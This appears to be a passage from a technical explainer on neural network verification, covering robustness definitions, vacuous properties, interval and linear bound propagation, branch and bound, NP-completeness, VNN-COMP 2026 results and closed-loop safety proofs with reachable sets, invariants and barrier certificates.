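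Two years later, in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) argued that this was too strict. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a picture shows a dog, but changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. If the software around it rejects every answer below 80%, the wrong answer does no harm. Their symmetric version therefore covers only pairs of inputs for which both confidences exceed *τ*.

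They compare the definitions on a small classifier with scores *x* and 0, which give the first class a probability of e^*x*/(e^*x* + 1). The class changes at *x* = 0, and the confidence exceeds 0.75 when |*x*| > ln 3 ≈ 1.10. With *τ* = 0.75 and *ε* = 1.5, the original definition fails because the input 1.1 has high confidence and −0.4, which is 1.5 away, has the other class. The symmetric version holds because high-confidence inputs of different classes are at least 2.19 apart. The original definition holds up to *ε* ≈ 1.10, and the symmetric one up to about twice that.

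The symmetric version is useful only if the system using the network rejects low-confidence answers. Both versions are trivially true of a network that is never confident, so the lowest threshold at which the property holds is informative. Athavale and colleagues found this threshold by binary search in 2024. Their tool handled 15 ReLUs, and its 2026 successor, TwoSafe, has verified networks with 500 ReLUs in one layer or six layers of 50. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) computes a similar minimum for each class.

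### Properties that are true for empty reasons

A property can also be true but uninformative about the network. Suppose someone enters the lower limit on the distance to an aircraft in feet, as 1,500, but the upper limit as a rescaled number, such as −0.3. No distance is both above 1,500 and below −0.3, so no input meets the precondition. A counterexample would have to meet it, so none exists, and the verifier correctly returns UNSAT. It would return the same result for any network and any postcondition.

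Hardware engineers call a property vacuous when it holds trivially. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of a system that never sends a request. The software described in the paper uses language models to write security properties for computer chips and discards vacuous ones. It applies a general test, in which part of a formula has no effect if replacing it with "true" gives the same result as replacing it with "false". None of the 11 earlier tools in the paper's comparison checks for vacuity.

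Applying this test to the postcondition of a network property takes one extra query. Every network passes if the postcondition is replaced with "true", so only the replacement with "false" needs checking, which a network passes only if no input meets the precondition. To check this, the specification writer deletes the negated postcondition from the original query and runs it again. The answer should now be SAT, with an example of an input that the property covers. If the precondition is a box, it is enough to check that no lower limit exceeds its upper limit. The query should also include the physical limits on each input, since a precondition that requires a heading of 3.2 rad can be satisfied arithmetically, but no aircraft can meet it if headings run from −π to π.

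A constant classifier, such as one that calls every image a dog, meets every requirement that nearby inputs get the same answer, even though the precondition is not empty. A constant network also satisfies monotonicity and the rule that a loan decision must not depend on gender. The replacement test detects this problem when applied to the precondition. If local robustness still holds after the author removes the limit on distance, the classifier gives the same answer everywhere.

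One remedy is to require the correct label around each example instead of an unchanged one, which rules out constant classifiers when the examples have at least two different labels. Another is to report the share of test examples that the network classifies both correctly and robustly. A third is to require that every output be reachable. For a collision-avoidance network, this means running one query for each of the five pieces of advice to check whether any realistic input produces it. SAT is the desired result here, because the input it finds is a useful example rather than a counterexample. Stronger requirements make it less likely that a network satisfies the specification trivially, but they can contradict each other, as the labels at 0 and 0.15 did.

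Claims about a whole system can be empty too. If the equations and the permitted starting states contradict each other, the system has no runs, so every controller counts as safe. A car that never moves also satisfies a requirement not to hit a wall. Designers can guard against the first problem by producing one permitted run, and against the second by requiring the car to reach its destination before a deadline.

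### Networks that comply and can be proved to comply

Suppose a specification consists of local robustness around a finite set of labelled examples and has no conflicts. Then a compliant network exists. With two classes, take the function

*g*(*x*) = (distance from *x* to the nearest B region) − (distance from *x* to the nearest A region)

The function *g* is positive throughout the A regions and negative throughout the B regions. For the inputs 0 and 0.15 with a radius of 0.05, the two regions are 0.05 apart, so *g* is at least 0.05 on the A region and at most −0.05 on the B region. By a classical theorem, neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired, so some network stays within 0.04 of *g* and therefore gives the right answer throughout both regions.

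A network may satisfy a specification even when a fast verifier cannot prove it, because fast verifiers compute only approximate bounds. The simplest method, interval analysis, replaces each number in the network with a range and calculates with the ranges. It ignores how the numbers depend on each other, so for *x* − *x* with *x* between 0 and 1 it gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

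The way a network computes a function therefore matters. These two networks compute the same function, which is 1 up to *x* = 0, falls to 0 at *x* = 1 and stays there:

- 1 − ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1)
- ReLU(1 − ReLU(*x*))

For inputs from 0 to 2, interval analysis gives an output range of −1 to 2 for the first network and the exact range, 0 to 1, for the second. Both networks satisfy the property that the output is at most 1, but interval analysis can prove it only for the second.

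In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain and any error *δ* > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function, and interval analysis of that network gives the function's minimum and maximum over any box of inputs to within *δ*. With *δ* = 0.04, such a network for *g* would satisfy the specification above, and interval analysis could prove it. So if engineers cannot find a certifiable network for a consistent specification of this kind, the reason is the size of the network or the training method, because a certifiable network does exist.

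The theorem gives no practical way to find one. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend the theorem to most common activation functions but note that the known constructions grow exponentially. They also prove, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, that no efficient construction exists, even when starting from a robust network.

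The existence theorem is compatible with a later theorem that seems to contradict it. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider three points on a line with alternating labels and let the robust regions grow until they almost touch. They show that for every network that classifies the points, interval analysis fails to prove some valid specification. The existence theorem still holds because it allows an error of *δ*. As the regions approach each other, the function must change sign in an ever smaller gap, and eventually any fixed error is too large.

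Interval analysis can fail to prove that a network with one hidden layer is robust, even when the gaps between differently labeled regions are wide. Mirman and colleagues place points 2 apart with alternating labels and require robustness within *α* of each point. Once there are 2/*α* + 5 points (rounded up), interval analysis cannot prove robustness for any network with one hidden layer, although some of these networks are robust. With *α* = 0.5, nine points are enough, even though the regions are 1 apart.

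Some more precise methods enclose the graph of each ReLU in a triangle, which keeps some of the relationships between variables that intervals lose. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that even with these methods, no ReLU network that computes max(*x*, *y*) gets exact bounds on every box of inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1, the simple network *y* + ReLU(*x* − *y*) gets an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

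Other methods enclose several ReLUs together. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show that these methods can also fail to prove true properties, however many ReLUs in a layer they combine. In one example, the first part of a network can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). The method uses convex shapes, and a convex shape that contains two points also contains every point between them, so it has to include (1, 1). The rest of the network would output 0 at that point, so the method cannot prove that the output is always positive, even though the network's actual minimum output is 1.

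Mao and colleagues also prove that there are two ways to avoid this limit. Engineers can rewrite the network with extra ReLUs so that it computes the same function but has exact bounds, or a verifier can divide the inputs into smaller convex regions and analyse each separately.

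## How a verifier proves or refutes a network property

Splitting a problem into smaller pieces helps even the crudest bounding method, and the best current verifiers rely on splitting. A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough that we can follow a verifier's whole run by hand.

### One complete run

The network computes

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

for inputs between −1 and 1, and the property is *y* ≤ 1. The output is simply the size of *x* without its sign, so the property is true, but a verifier has to establish this from the weights.

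Interval analysis starts from the range of *x*, which is −1 to 1. The range of −*x* is the same, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum is between 0 and 2. The bound *y* ≤ 2 is correct, but it does not settle whether *y* ever exceeds 1. The bound is loose because it allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1.

The verifier now splits the inputs at *x* = 0 and repeats the calculation on each half:

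| Inputs | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(−*x*) | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Every permitted input lies in one of the halves, and *y* is at most 1 in both, so the proof is complete.

If the property is *y* ≤ 0.9 instead, the bound of 1 on each half is too high, and no further splitting can produce a proof because the property is false. Running the network on *x* = 1 gives *y* = 1, which is a counterexample. Many verifiers look for a counterexample before they calculate any bounds, using an attack, which is a search that starts from some input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most increases the output or brings it closest to a violation. From *x* = 0.3, the attack would raise *x* until it reached 1. Splitting also helps this search, because interval analysis can rule out every input from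 −0.9 to 0 and from 0 to 0.9, leaving only the two ends to search.

### Encoding each ReLU as two cases

An exact method avoids loose bounds altogether. Bollig writes a ReLU with input *z* and output *r* as a choice between two cases:

- *z* ≤ 0 and *r* = 0
- *z* > 0 and *r* = *z*

Apart from its ReLUs, a ReLU network is linear, so the query becomes a set of linear conditions joined by "and" and "or". Once the verifier picks a case for every ReLU, only linear conditions remain, and linear programming can quickly check whether they have a solution.

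Each of the two ReLUs in the example is either active or inactive, which gives four combinations. One is impossible, because *x* and −*x* cannot both be positive. In the other three, *y* equals 0, *x* or −*x*, and none of these exceeds 1 on the permitted inputs, so the query for *y* > 1 is UNSAT.

Listing every combination soon becomes impractical. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which handle logical formulas containing arithmetic, choose cases one at a time and backtrack as soon as the conditions contradict each other. A single contradiction can eliminate a huge number of combinations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that the verifier NeuralSAT also records each impossible combination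 so it can skip every later branch that contains it.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable *d* that must be 0 or 1. If *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the conditions are

*r* ≥ 0, *r* ≥ *z*, *r* ≤ *u*·*d* and *r* ≤ *z* − *l*·(1 − *d*)

Setting *d* = 1 forces *r* = *z*, and *d* = 0 forces *r* = 0. A general-purpose optimiser can then search for the largest possible output. If it temporarily allows *d* to be a fraction, the conditions describe the triangle that some approximate methods draw around the graph of a ReLU. Tighter values of *l* and *u* shrink the triangle, so the optimiser has fewer cases to try. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses this formulation for smaller networks and first calculates *l* and *u* with a faster method.

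### Linear bound propagation

That faster method is linear bound propagation. Unlike interval analysis, it keeps each bound as a linear function of the input for as long as possible. The version called CROWN places a ReLU between two straight lines. If *z* lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, then

*λz* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

where *λ* can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph.

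In the example, both ReLUs have *l* = −1 and *u* = 1. The upper lines are

ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2

When the verifier adds them, *x* cancels and leaves *y* ≤ 1. This proves the original property without any splitting.

The choice of *λ* matters for lower bounds. Suppose the property is *y* ≥ −0.5. With *λ* = 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, the bound is *y* ≥ *x*, which allows *y* to be as low as −1. With the same *λ* for both, *x* cancels again and the bound is *y* ≥ 0, which proves the property. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good values of *λ* using gradient-based optimization, as in network training. Any value from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so a poor search can loosen the bound but not make it wrong.

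In a network with many layers, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines until only the network's inputs remain. It then sets each input to whichever end of its range gives the worst result. To draw the lines for a layer, it first needs *l* and *u* for every ReLU in that layer, which it can calculate the same way from the earlier layers.

Errors in these intermediate limits accumulate. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the calculation between two graphics processors to save memory, and one of their methods used interval analysis for some of the limits. On a two-layer digit classifier, the bounds matched those from a single processor to within rounding. On a six-layer classifier, the bounds were still sound but looser by up to 792.

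### Branch and bound

Linear bounds can be too loose even for a network with a single ReLU. The earlier network, *b* + ReLU(*a* − *b*), computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, but linear bounds only show that its output is at most 1.5. The verifier can tighten this by splitting on the sign of *a* − *b*. If *a* − *b* is positive, the output is *b* + (*a* − *b*) = *a*. Otherwise, the output is *b*. Since both inputs are at most 1, so is the output.

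In branch and bound, the verifier calculates bounds for a problem and, if they do not settle it, splits it into two subproblems and repeats the process on each. It discards every subproblem where the bounds prove the property. The run ends with a proof when no subproblems remain, with a refutation when the verifier finds a counterexample, or with "unknown" when time runs out. In exact arithmetic, the method is complete for ReLU networks because there are only finitely many ReLUs to split, and a subproblem with every ReLU fixed as active or inactive is linear.

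A verifier can split the range of an input, as in the first example, or split a ReLU into its two cases. Splitting input ranges suits networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for an image with 3,072 pixel values gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers for image networks usually split ReLUs.

Splitting a ReLU adds a condition that the bounds should take into account. Suppose the verifier is computing a lower bound on *y* in the first example and considers the case *x* ≥ 0. The first ReLU then equals *x*, and with *λ* = 0 for the second, the bound is *y* ≥ *x*. Over the original input range, the right side can still be as low as −1. But in this case *βx* is nonnegative for any *β* ≥ 0, so subtracting it from the right side gives another valid bound, *y* ≥ *x* − *βx*. With *β* = 1, this becomes *y* ≥ 0.

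β-CROWN builds such terms into the backward calculation. It does not have to solve a separate linear program for each subproblem, so a graphics processor can calculate bounds for thousands of them at once. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes and the *β* values together. It also derives extra conditions from subproblems it has already ruled out and uses them to tighten the bounds on the others. Memory limits this approach. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that during branch and bound the adjustable slopes, which the verifier stores separately for each ReLU, were a bigger memory obstacle than the network's weights.

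### What "proved", "refuted" and "unknown" establish

"Proved" means no input in the stated set violates the property, provided the verifier is sound. Bugs and rounding errors can make it unsound. "Refuted" means at least one input violates the property, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the counterexample. A counterexample does not show how common violations are, or whether such an input would occur in use. "Unknown" means only that the verifier did not finish or its bounds were too loose, so the property may be true or false.

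Ladner and colleagues report tests of image classifiers that produced all three answers. One network, trained to make proofs easier, correctly classified 83.5% of 10,000 small photographs. For each photograph, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to determine whether the classification stayed correct when every pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of the full range. It proved this for 66.0% of the photographs and ran out of time on 6.6%. Another 11% or so were classified correctly in their original form but incorrectly after a permitted change. The number of proofs alone does not distinguish these refutations from the unknowns.

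A failed attack also leaves the result "unknown", however long it ran, because it tests only finitely many inputs. Consider the network *y* = 200·ReLU(*x* − 0.99) for inputs between 0 and 1, and the property *y* ≤ 1. The output is 0 for every input up to 0.99 and violates the property for inputs above 0.995. The function is flat below 0.99, so its gradient gives an attack that starts there no direction to move in.

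The VNN-COMP benchmark SoundnessBench contains networks with counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. An entry called SuperSimple combined one such attack with linear bounds but did no splitting. Its attack found no counterexamples in the benchmark's 60 problems, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

An UNSAT answer is not always a proof. Another entry, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and answers UNSAT if the range between them contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox answered every problem correctly in two benchmarks. In a benchmark of image generators, it gave two wrong answers but received credit for nine proofs, one more than any of the contest's three leading tools. The contest accepts an UNSAT answer unless somebody produces a counterexample, so its count of "verified" properties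 can include correct guesses.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that deciding such queries for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be efficiently translated into it. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

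The query is in NP because a solution can list which case applies to each ReLU, and linear programming can then quickly check whether a counterexample fits those cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that Katz and colleagues showed the query is as hard as any problem in NP by translating a standard problem, 3-SAT, into it. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three parts with "or", as in "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true.

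A ReLU network can check such a formula if 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*" fails only when *a* and *b* are 0 and *c* is 1, so ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 1 when the clause fails and 0 otherwise. The network's inputs can also be fractions, which have no meaning in the formula. To exclude them, the network computes

ReLU(*v*) − ReLU(2*v* − 1)

for each variable *v*, which is 0 when *v* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The query then asks for an input at which all these quantities are 0. It has a solution exactly when the formula does.

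Encoding a SAT formula as a verification problem takes a single hidden layer, with one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so verification is NP-hard even for shallow networks. A VNN-COMP benchmark called SAT ReLU uses networks of this size to test verifiers on problems with known answers. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 problems, which had up to 100 variables. Unless P = NP, NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every network, but many individual problems can still be easy.

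The result also explains why a refutation is easier to check than a proof. A counterexample is short, but nobody knows how to write a short certificate of UNSAT for every network. The contest's organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs of their UNSAT answers.

Bollig shows that an algorithm can decide even ReLU-network specifications that mix "for all" with "there is". The proof turns the specification's formula into an automaton, a simple abstract machine that reads the binary digits of real numbers. The formula has a solution exactly when the automaton accepts some infinite string of digits, which an algorithm can check. This approach depends on the network being made of linear pieces. For smooth activation functions, the exact difficulty of verification is still an open question.

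### Transformers that read inputs of any length

A transformer encoder can read a sequence of any length. Each layer updates the numbers at every position using numbers from other positions, which a mechanism called attention selects or weights. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether a given encoder accepts at least one sequence by outputting 1. They prove that this question is undecidable for an idealised class of encoders, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every encoder in the class.

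The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The player arranges tiles in a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The rules specify which tile must come first, which must be last, and which pairs may be neighbours in a row or column. No algorithm can decide, for every set of rules, whether a valid triangle of some size exists.

Sälzer and colleagues write a triangle of tiles as a sequence, row by row, and build a four-layer encoder to check it. The first two layers calculate each tile's row and column. The third uses attention to compare each tile with its neighbours, and the fourth checks that all the comparisons succeeded. The encoder accepts a sequence exactly when it describes a valid triangle, so an algorithm that could always tell whether an encoder accepts at least one sequence could also solve the puzzle of whether a valid triangle exists.

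The result rules out a fully automatic verifier that is both sound and complete for this class, but a verifier that sometimes answers "unknown" is still possible. The proof assumes sequences of unlimited length, numbers whose precision can grow with the sequence, and attention that gives all the weight to the highest-scoring positions. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for softmax, the smoother form of attention common in practice.

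The question becomes decidable if the sequences have a maximum length, because an algorithm can try them all. It is also decidable if the encoder stores every number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. Such an encoder can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so if it accepts a very long sequence, some stretch of that sequence can be removed without changing the output. If the encoder also represents positions in a repeating pattern and accepts any sequence at all, it accepts one of at most exponential length, so a search up to that length answers the question.

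Such a search is too slow to be practical in the general case. With fixed-width numbers and arbitrary representations of position, the problem is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Verification is decidable for an image transformer with a fixed input size, but it is still difficult in practice.

### VNN-COMP 2026

The contest measures what verifiers can do within a time limit. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit that the benchmark's proposer chooses. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it; otherwise it enters the extended track.

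Scores on each benchmark are scaled so that the best tool gets 100, so a benchmark of 12 problems counts as much as one of 1,080. A wrong answer loses as many points as 15 correct answers earn. On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT answered 963 of 1,080 problems correctly but scored zero because it got 86 wrong.

α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, PyRAT third with 1,814 and NeuralSAT fourth with 1,726. The first three finished in the same order in the extended track, where α,β-CROWN solved every problem. It had also won each year from 2021 to 2025. The field has grown quickly: Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, compared with 13 tools and 24 benchmarks a year later.

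Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The contest recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck and one from α,β-CROWN.

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), finding 1,182 counterexamples and proving 1,982 properties. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples but proved only 544 properties. A basic attack therefore finds most of the counterexamples in these benchmarks, while proofs depend much more on advanced methods such as splitting.

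At least one tool solved every problem in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The table lists two of these, ACAS Xu and VGG-16, and the 11 others:

| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Problems | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 99% |
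| ml4acopf (power grids) | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 99% |
| SoundnessBench (hidden counterexamples) | 1.7 million | 60 | 98% |
| cGAN (image generation) | 0.5–68 million | 21 | 95% |
| YOLO (object detection, simplified) | Unclear | 72 | 92% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
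| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Challenging Certified Training (small photographs) | Not stated | 60 | 63% |
| Vision transformers (small photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62%, excluding one doubtful result |

Some of the original ACAS Xu runs took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. On the traffic-sign problems, tools refuted some properties but proved none.

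The percentages also depend on how the proposers chose the problems. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that basic CROWN could verify. For Challenging Certified Training, they deliberately included many problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds, although it had run out of time on only 5% of the 60,000 problems they chose from.

### Why the largest networks are not the hardest

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because a verifier needs to split a ReLU only if its input can be both positive and negative within the stated set. VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the VGG-16 properties. In the first example, if *x* is between 0.5 and 1, both ReLUs have a fixed case and the network is *y* = *x*. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks to compute the same function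 with more ReLUs that can switch, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Properties specified for large networks usually cover very small sets of inputs. Each VGG-16 property concerns changes to one photograph. Some allow only one pixel to change, while others allow small changes to all 150,528 pixel values. MetaRoom covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A proof about such a set does not cover a photograph taken from a slightly different position.

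Other large networks have few inputs. The image generators in cGAN have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, each with a narrow range. One benchmark uses artificial networks with up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero weights, and only two inputs, each covering the full range from −2 to 2.

The two vision transformers are small, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, roughly a two-thousandth as many as VGG-16. Their designers made verification easier by reducing the number of layers and attention heads and replacing one standard operation with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each property allows pixel values to change by up to 1/255, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties.

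The tool ACT answered UNSAT to all 200, but this result deserves little weight. The proposers had removed almost every image for which an attack found a counterexample, so a program that always answered UNSAT would probably do as well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

The language benchmark, safeNLP, covers even less of its system. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The verifiers analyse only the classifier. Each property covers a box around the lists for several versions of one sentence, but the box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence. Of the 1,080 properties, 662 are false, though a counterexample at one of those points might not be something a user could type.

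## How a whole system is shown to stay safe

A network verifier analyses a single pass from inputs to outputs, but a safety proof for a closed loop has to cover the network and the plant together over every permitted run.

### The claim in symbols

Akinwande and colleagues state the system claim formally, using *I* for the set of permitted starting states and *A*(*t*) for the set of unsafe states at step *t*, up to the horizon *T*. They add a set *G* of goal states for systems that must reach one.

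Let *X*ₜ be the reachable set at step *t*: every state the system can be in after *t* steps, whatever the permitted start and disturbances. It begins as *X*₀ = *I*, and applying the plant equations to every state in *X*ₜ, with every permitted disturbance, gives *X*ₜ₊₁. The claim then has two conditions:

- **Avoid:** for every step *t* from 0 to *T*, *X*ₜ contains no state in *A*(*t*).
- **Reach:** for every start in *I*, there is a step no later than *T* at which the system is in *G*, whatever the disturbances have been.

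Akinwande and colleagues call a system safe if it meets both. The avoid condition alone is the safety claim defined earlier.

### What "all conditions" covers

A proof "for all conditions" covers only the conditions included in the model. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual contest for tools that verify whole systems. In one benchmark, a car travels at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 m behind another travelling at about 32 m/s. The lead car then receives a constant braking command of 2 m/s². The tools try to prove that for the next 5 s the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 s.

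All four tools in the contest proved this. Their proofs cover the first five seconds from every starting position and speed in the stated ranges. They assume one fixed braking command for the lead car and no disturbances, so they do not cover a lead car that brakes at 5 m/s² or a third car that cuts in.

In another benchmark, a network advises a pilot every second on how to avoid an approaching aircraft, and the pilot can respond to most advice with one of several accelerations. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 ft apart vertically for ten steps. When the pilot's aircraft starts by descending at 22.5 ft/s, this requirement holds if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but not if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest together. Even a proof for the second strategy would not cover every pilot, because a choice that keeps the aircraft farther apart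 now can lead to worse advice later.

### Forward reachable sets

The most common method encloses the reachable sets one step at a time:

1. Enclose the permitted starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's commands for every state in that shape, for instance by linear bound propagation.
3. Use the plant equations to bound the next state for all those states, commands and disturbances, and enclose the result in a new shape.
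4. Check that the new shape contains no unsafe state, then repeat from step 2 until the horizon.

Each shape contains the true reachable set and usually some extra states. If no shape contains an unsafe state, the avoid condition holds. If one does, the result is "unknown", because the unsafe state may be one of the extra states. Proving that the condition fails requires an actual run that reaches an unsafe state. Ordinary simulation only approximates continuous motion, so when the tool CORA finds a violating run by simulation, it recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds.

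A physical system also moves between control steps. A robot travelling at 10 m/s with a control step of 0.2 s covers 2 m between decisions, so checking only its position at each decision could miss a collision with a wall 1 m thick. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) therefore encloses two sets at each step, the states possible at the next decision and a "tube" of all the states on the way there.

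### How errors grow from step to step

Suppose the state is a single number *x* that starts between −1 and 1, and states beyond ±2 are unsafe. The controller outputs −0.5*x*, which is added to the current state, so the next state is *x* − 0.5*x* = 0.5*x*. The state halves at every step, so it stays between −1 and 1 and the system is safe.

An analysis that bounds the two terms separately misses this. It adds the highest *x*, 1, to the highest output, 0.5, and gets an upper bound of 1.5 for the next state, although the output is 0.5 only when *x* is −1. From a range of ±1.5, the output can reach ±0.75, so the computed range after two steps is ±2.25 and the analysis raises a false alarm.

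| Step | True range | Separate bounds | Separate bounds, with the start split at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | ±1 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 (false alarm) | ±1.25 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±3.38 | ±1.75 |
| 4 | ±0.063 | ±5.06 | ±2.56 (false alarm) |

Interval analysis introduces the same error inside a network, but in a loop the error multiplies at every step. Analysing positive and negative starting values separately delays the false alarm until step four.

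*POLAR-Express* (2023) explains that tight reachable sets require tracking how states depend on each other, both around the loop and across time steps. Akinwande and colleagues use two versions of the forward method. The "concrete" version keeps only a box at each step, like the separate bounds in the table. The "symbolic" version keeps linear bounds in terms of the starting state and all the disturbances so far. In the example, it would record the state after two steps as 0.25 times the starting state, which is exact.

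Tracking dependencies takes more computation. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, observed that the fast methods of the time were too loose to verify useful properties, and the tighter ones were too slow to run while a robot was operating. They proposed a faster method with somewhat looser bounds and used some of the time saved to split the starting set, which more than made up for the looseness.

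Boxes also lose the relationships between state variables. If a plant rotates a square of states by 45° at each step, the smallest upright box around the result is √2 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, got better results than their own tool on vehicles that turn.

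### Invariants

An invariant can prove safety without following the system step by step. It is a set *S* of states that meets three conditions:

- *S* contains every permitted starting state.
- *S* contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in *S*, one step leads to another state in *S*, whatever the permitted disturbance.

The system starts in *S* and no step can take it out of *S*, so it is safe for all time. In the example, the range from −1 to 1 is an invariant because halving any number in the range gives a number that is also in the range.

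If a disturbance can add or subtract up to 0.9 at each step, the state can leave that range, for example by going from 1 to 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. But a state that starts between −1.8 and 1.8 stays there, because 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.9 = 1.8. This range still excludes the unsafe states beyond ±2.

*S* can rarely include every state that is not unsafe. The car that brakes too late has not yet crashed when it is 10 m from the obstacle, but it can no longer stop in time. An invariant must leave out all such states, and finding one that does is usually the hard part.

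A forward analysis sometimes finds an invariant by itself. Kresse and colleagues check whether the states enclosed at one step all lie within those enclosed at the step before. If they do, every step from the earlier set ends inside it, so the system is safe for all time as long as no tube so far contains an unsafe state. In the original example, this check succeeds after one step with exact bounds, because ±1 shrinks to ±0.5, but never succeeds with the separate bounds, because they grow at every step.

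### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function *b* that assigns a number to each state so that

- *b*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every starting state *x*;
- *b*(*x*) > 0 for every unsafe state *x*;
- *b*(next state) ≤ *b*(*x*) for every state *x* and every permitted disturbance.

A run starts at or below zero and *b* never increases, so the run cannot reach an unsafe state. For continuous motion, where the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*, *u*(*x*), *d*) under the disturbance *d*, the last condition becomes

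∇*b*(*x*)·*f*(*x*, *u*(*x*), *d*) ≤ 0

The left side is the rate at which *b* changes as the system moves. Prajna and Jadbabaie used certificates of this kind in 2004.

In the example without disturbances, *b*(*x*) = *x*² − 1 works. It is at most 0 for starts between −1 and 1, above 3 for states beyond ±2, and never increases when *x* halves. With disturbances of up to 0.9, it fails because a disturbance can move the state from 0 to 0.9, which increases *b*. The function max(0, |*x*| − 1.8) works instead. In both cases, the states where *b* is at most 0 form an invariant.

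Errors do not build up over time with this method, because the last condition concerns only one step. The condition applies to a fixed function made up of the network, the plant equations and *b*, so a network verifier can check it if the network file includes the plant equations, as in the cersyve benchmark. One proof then covers every step of every run.

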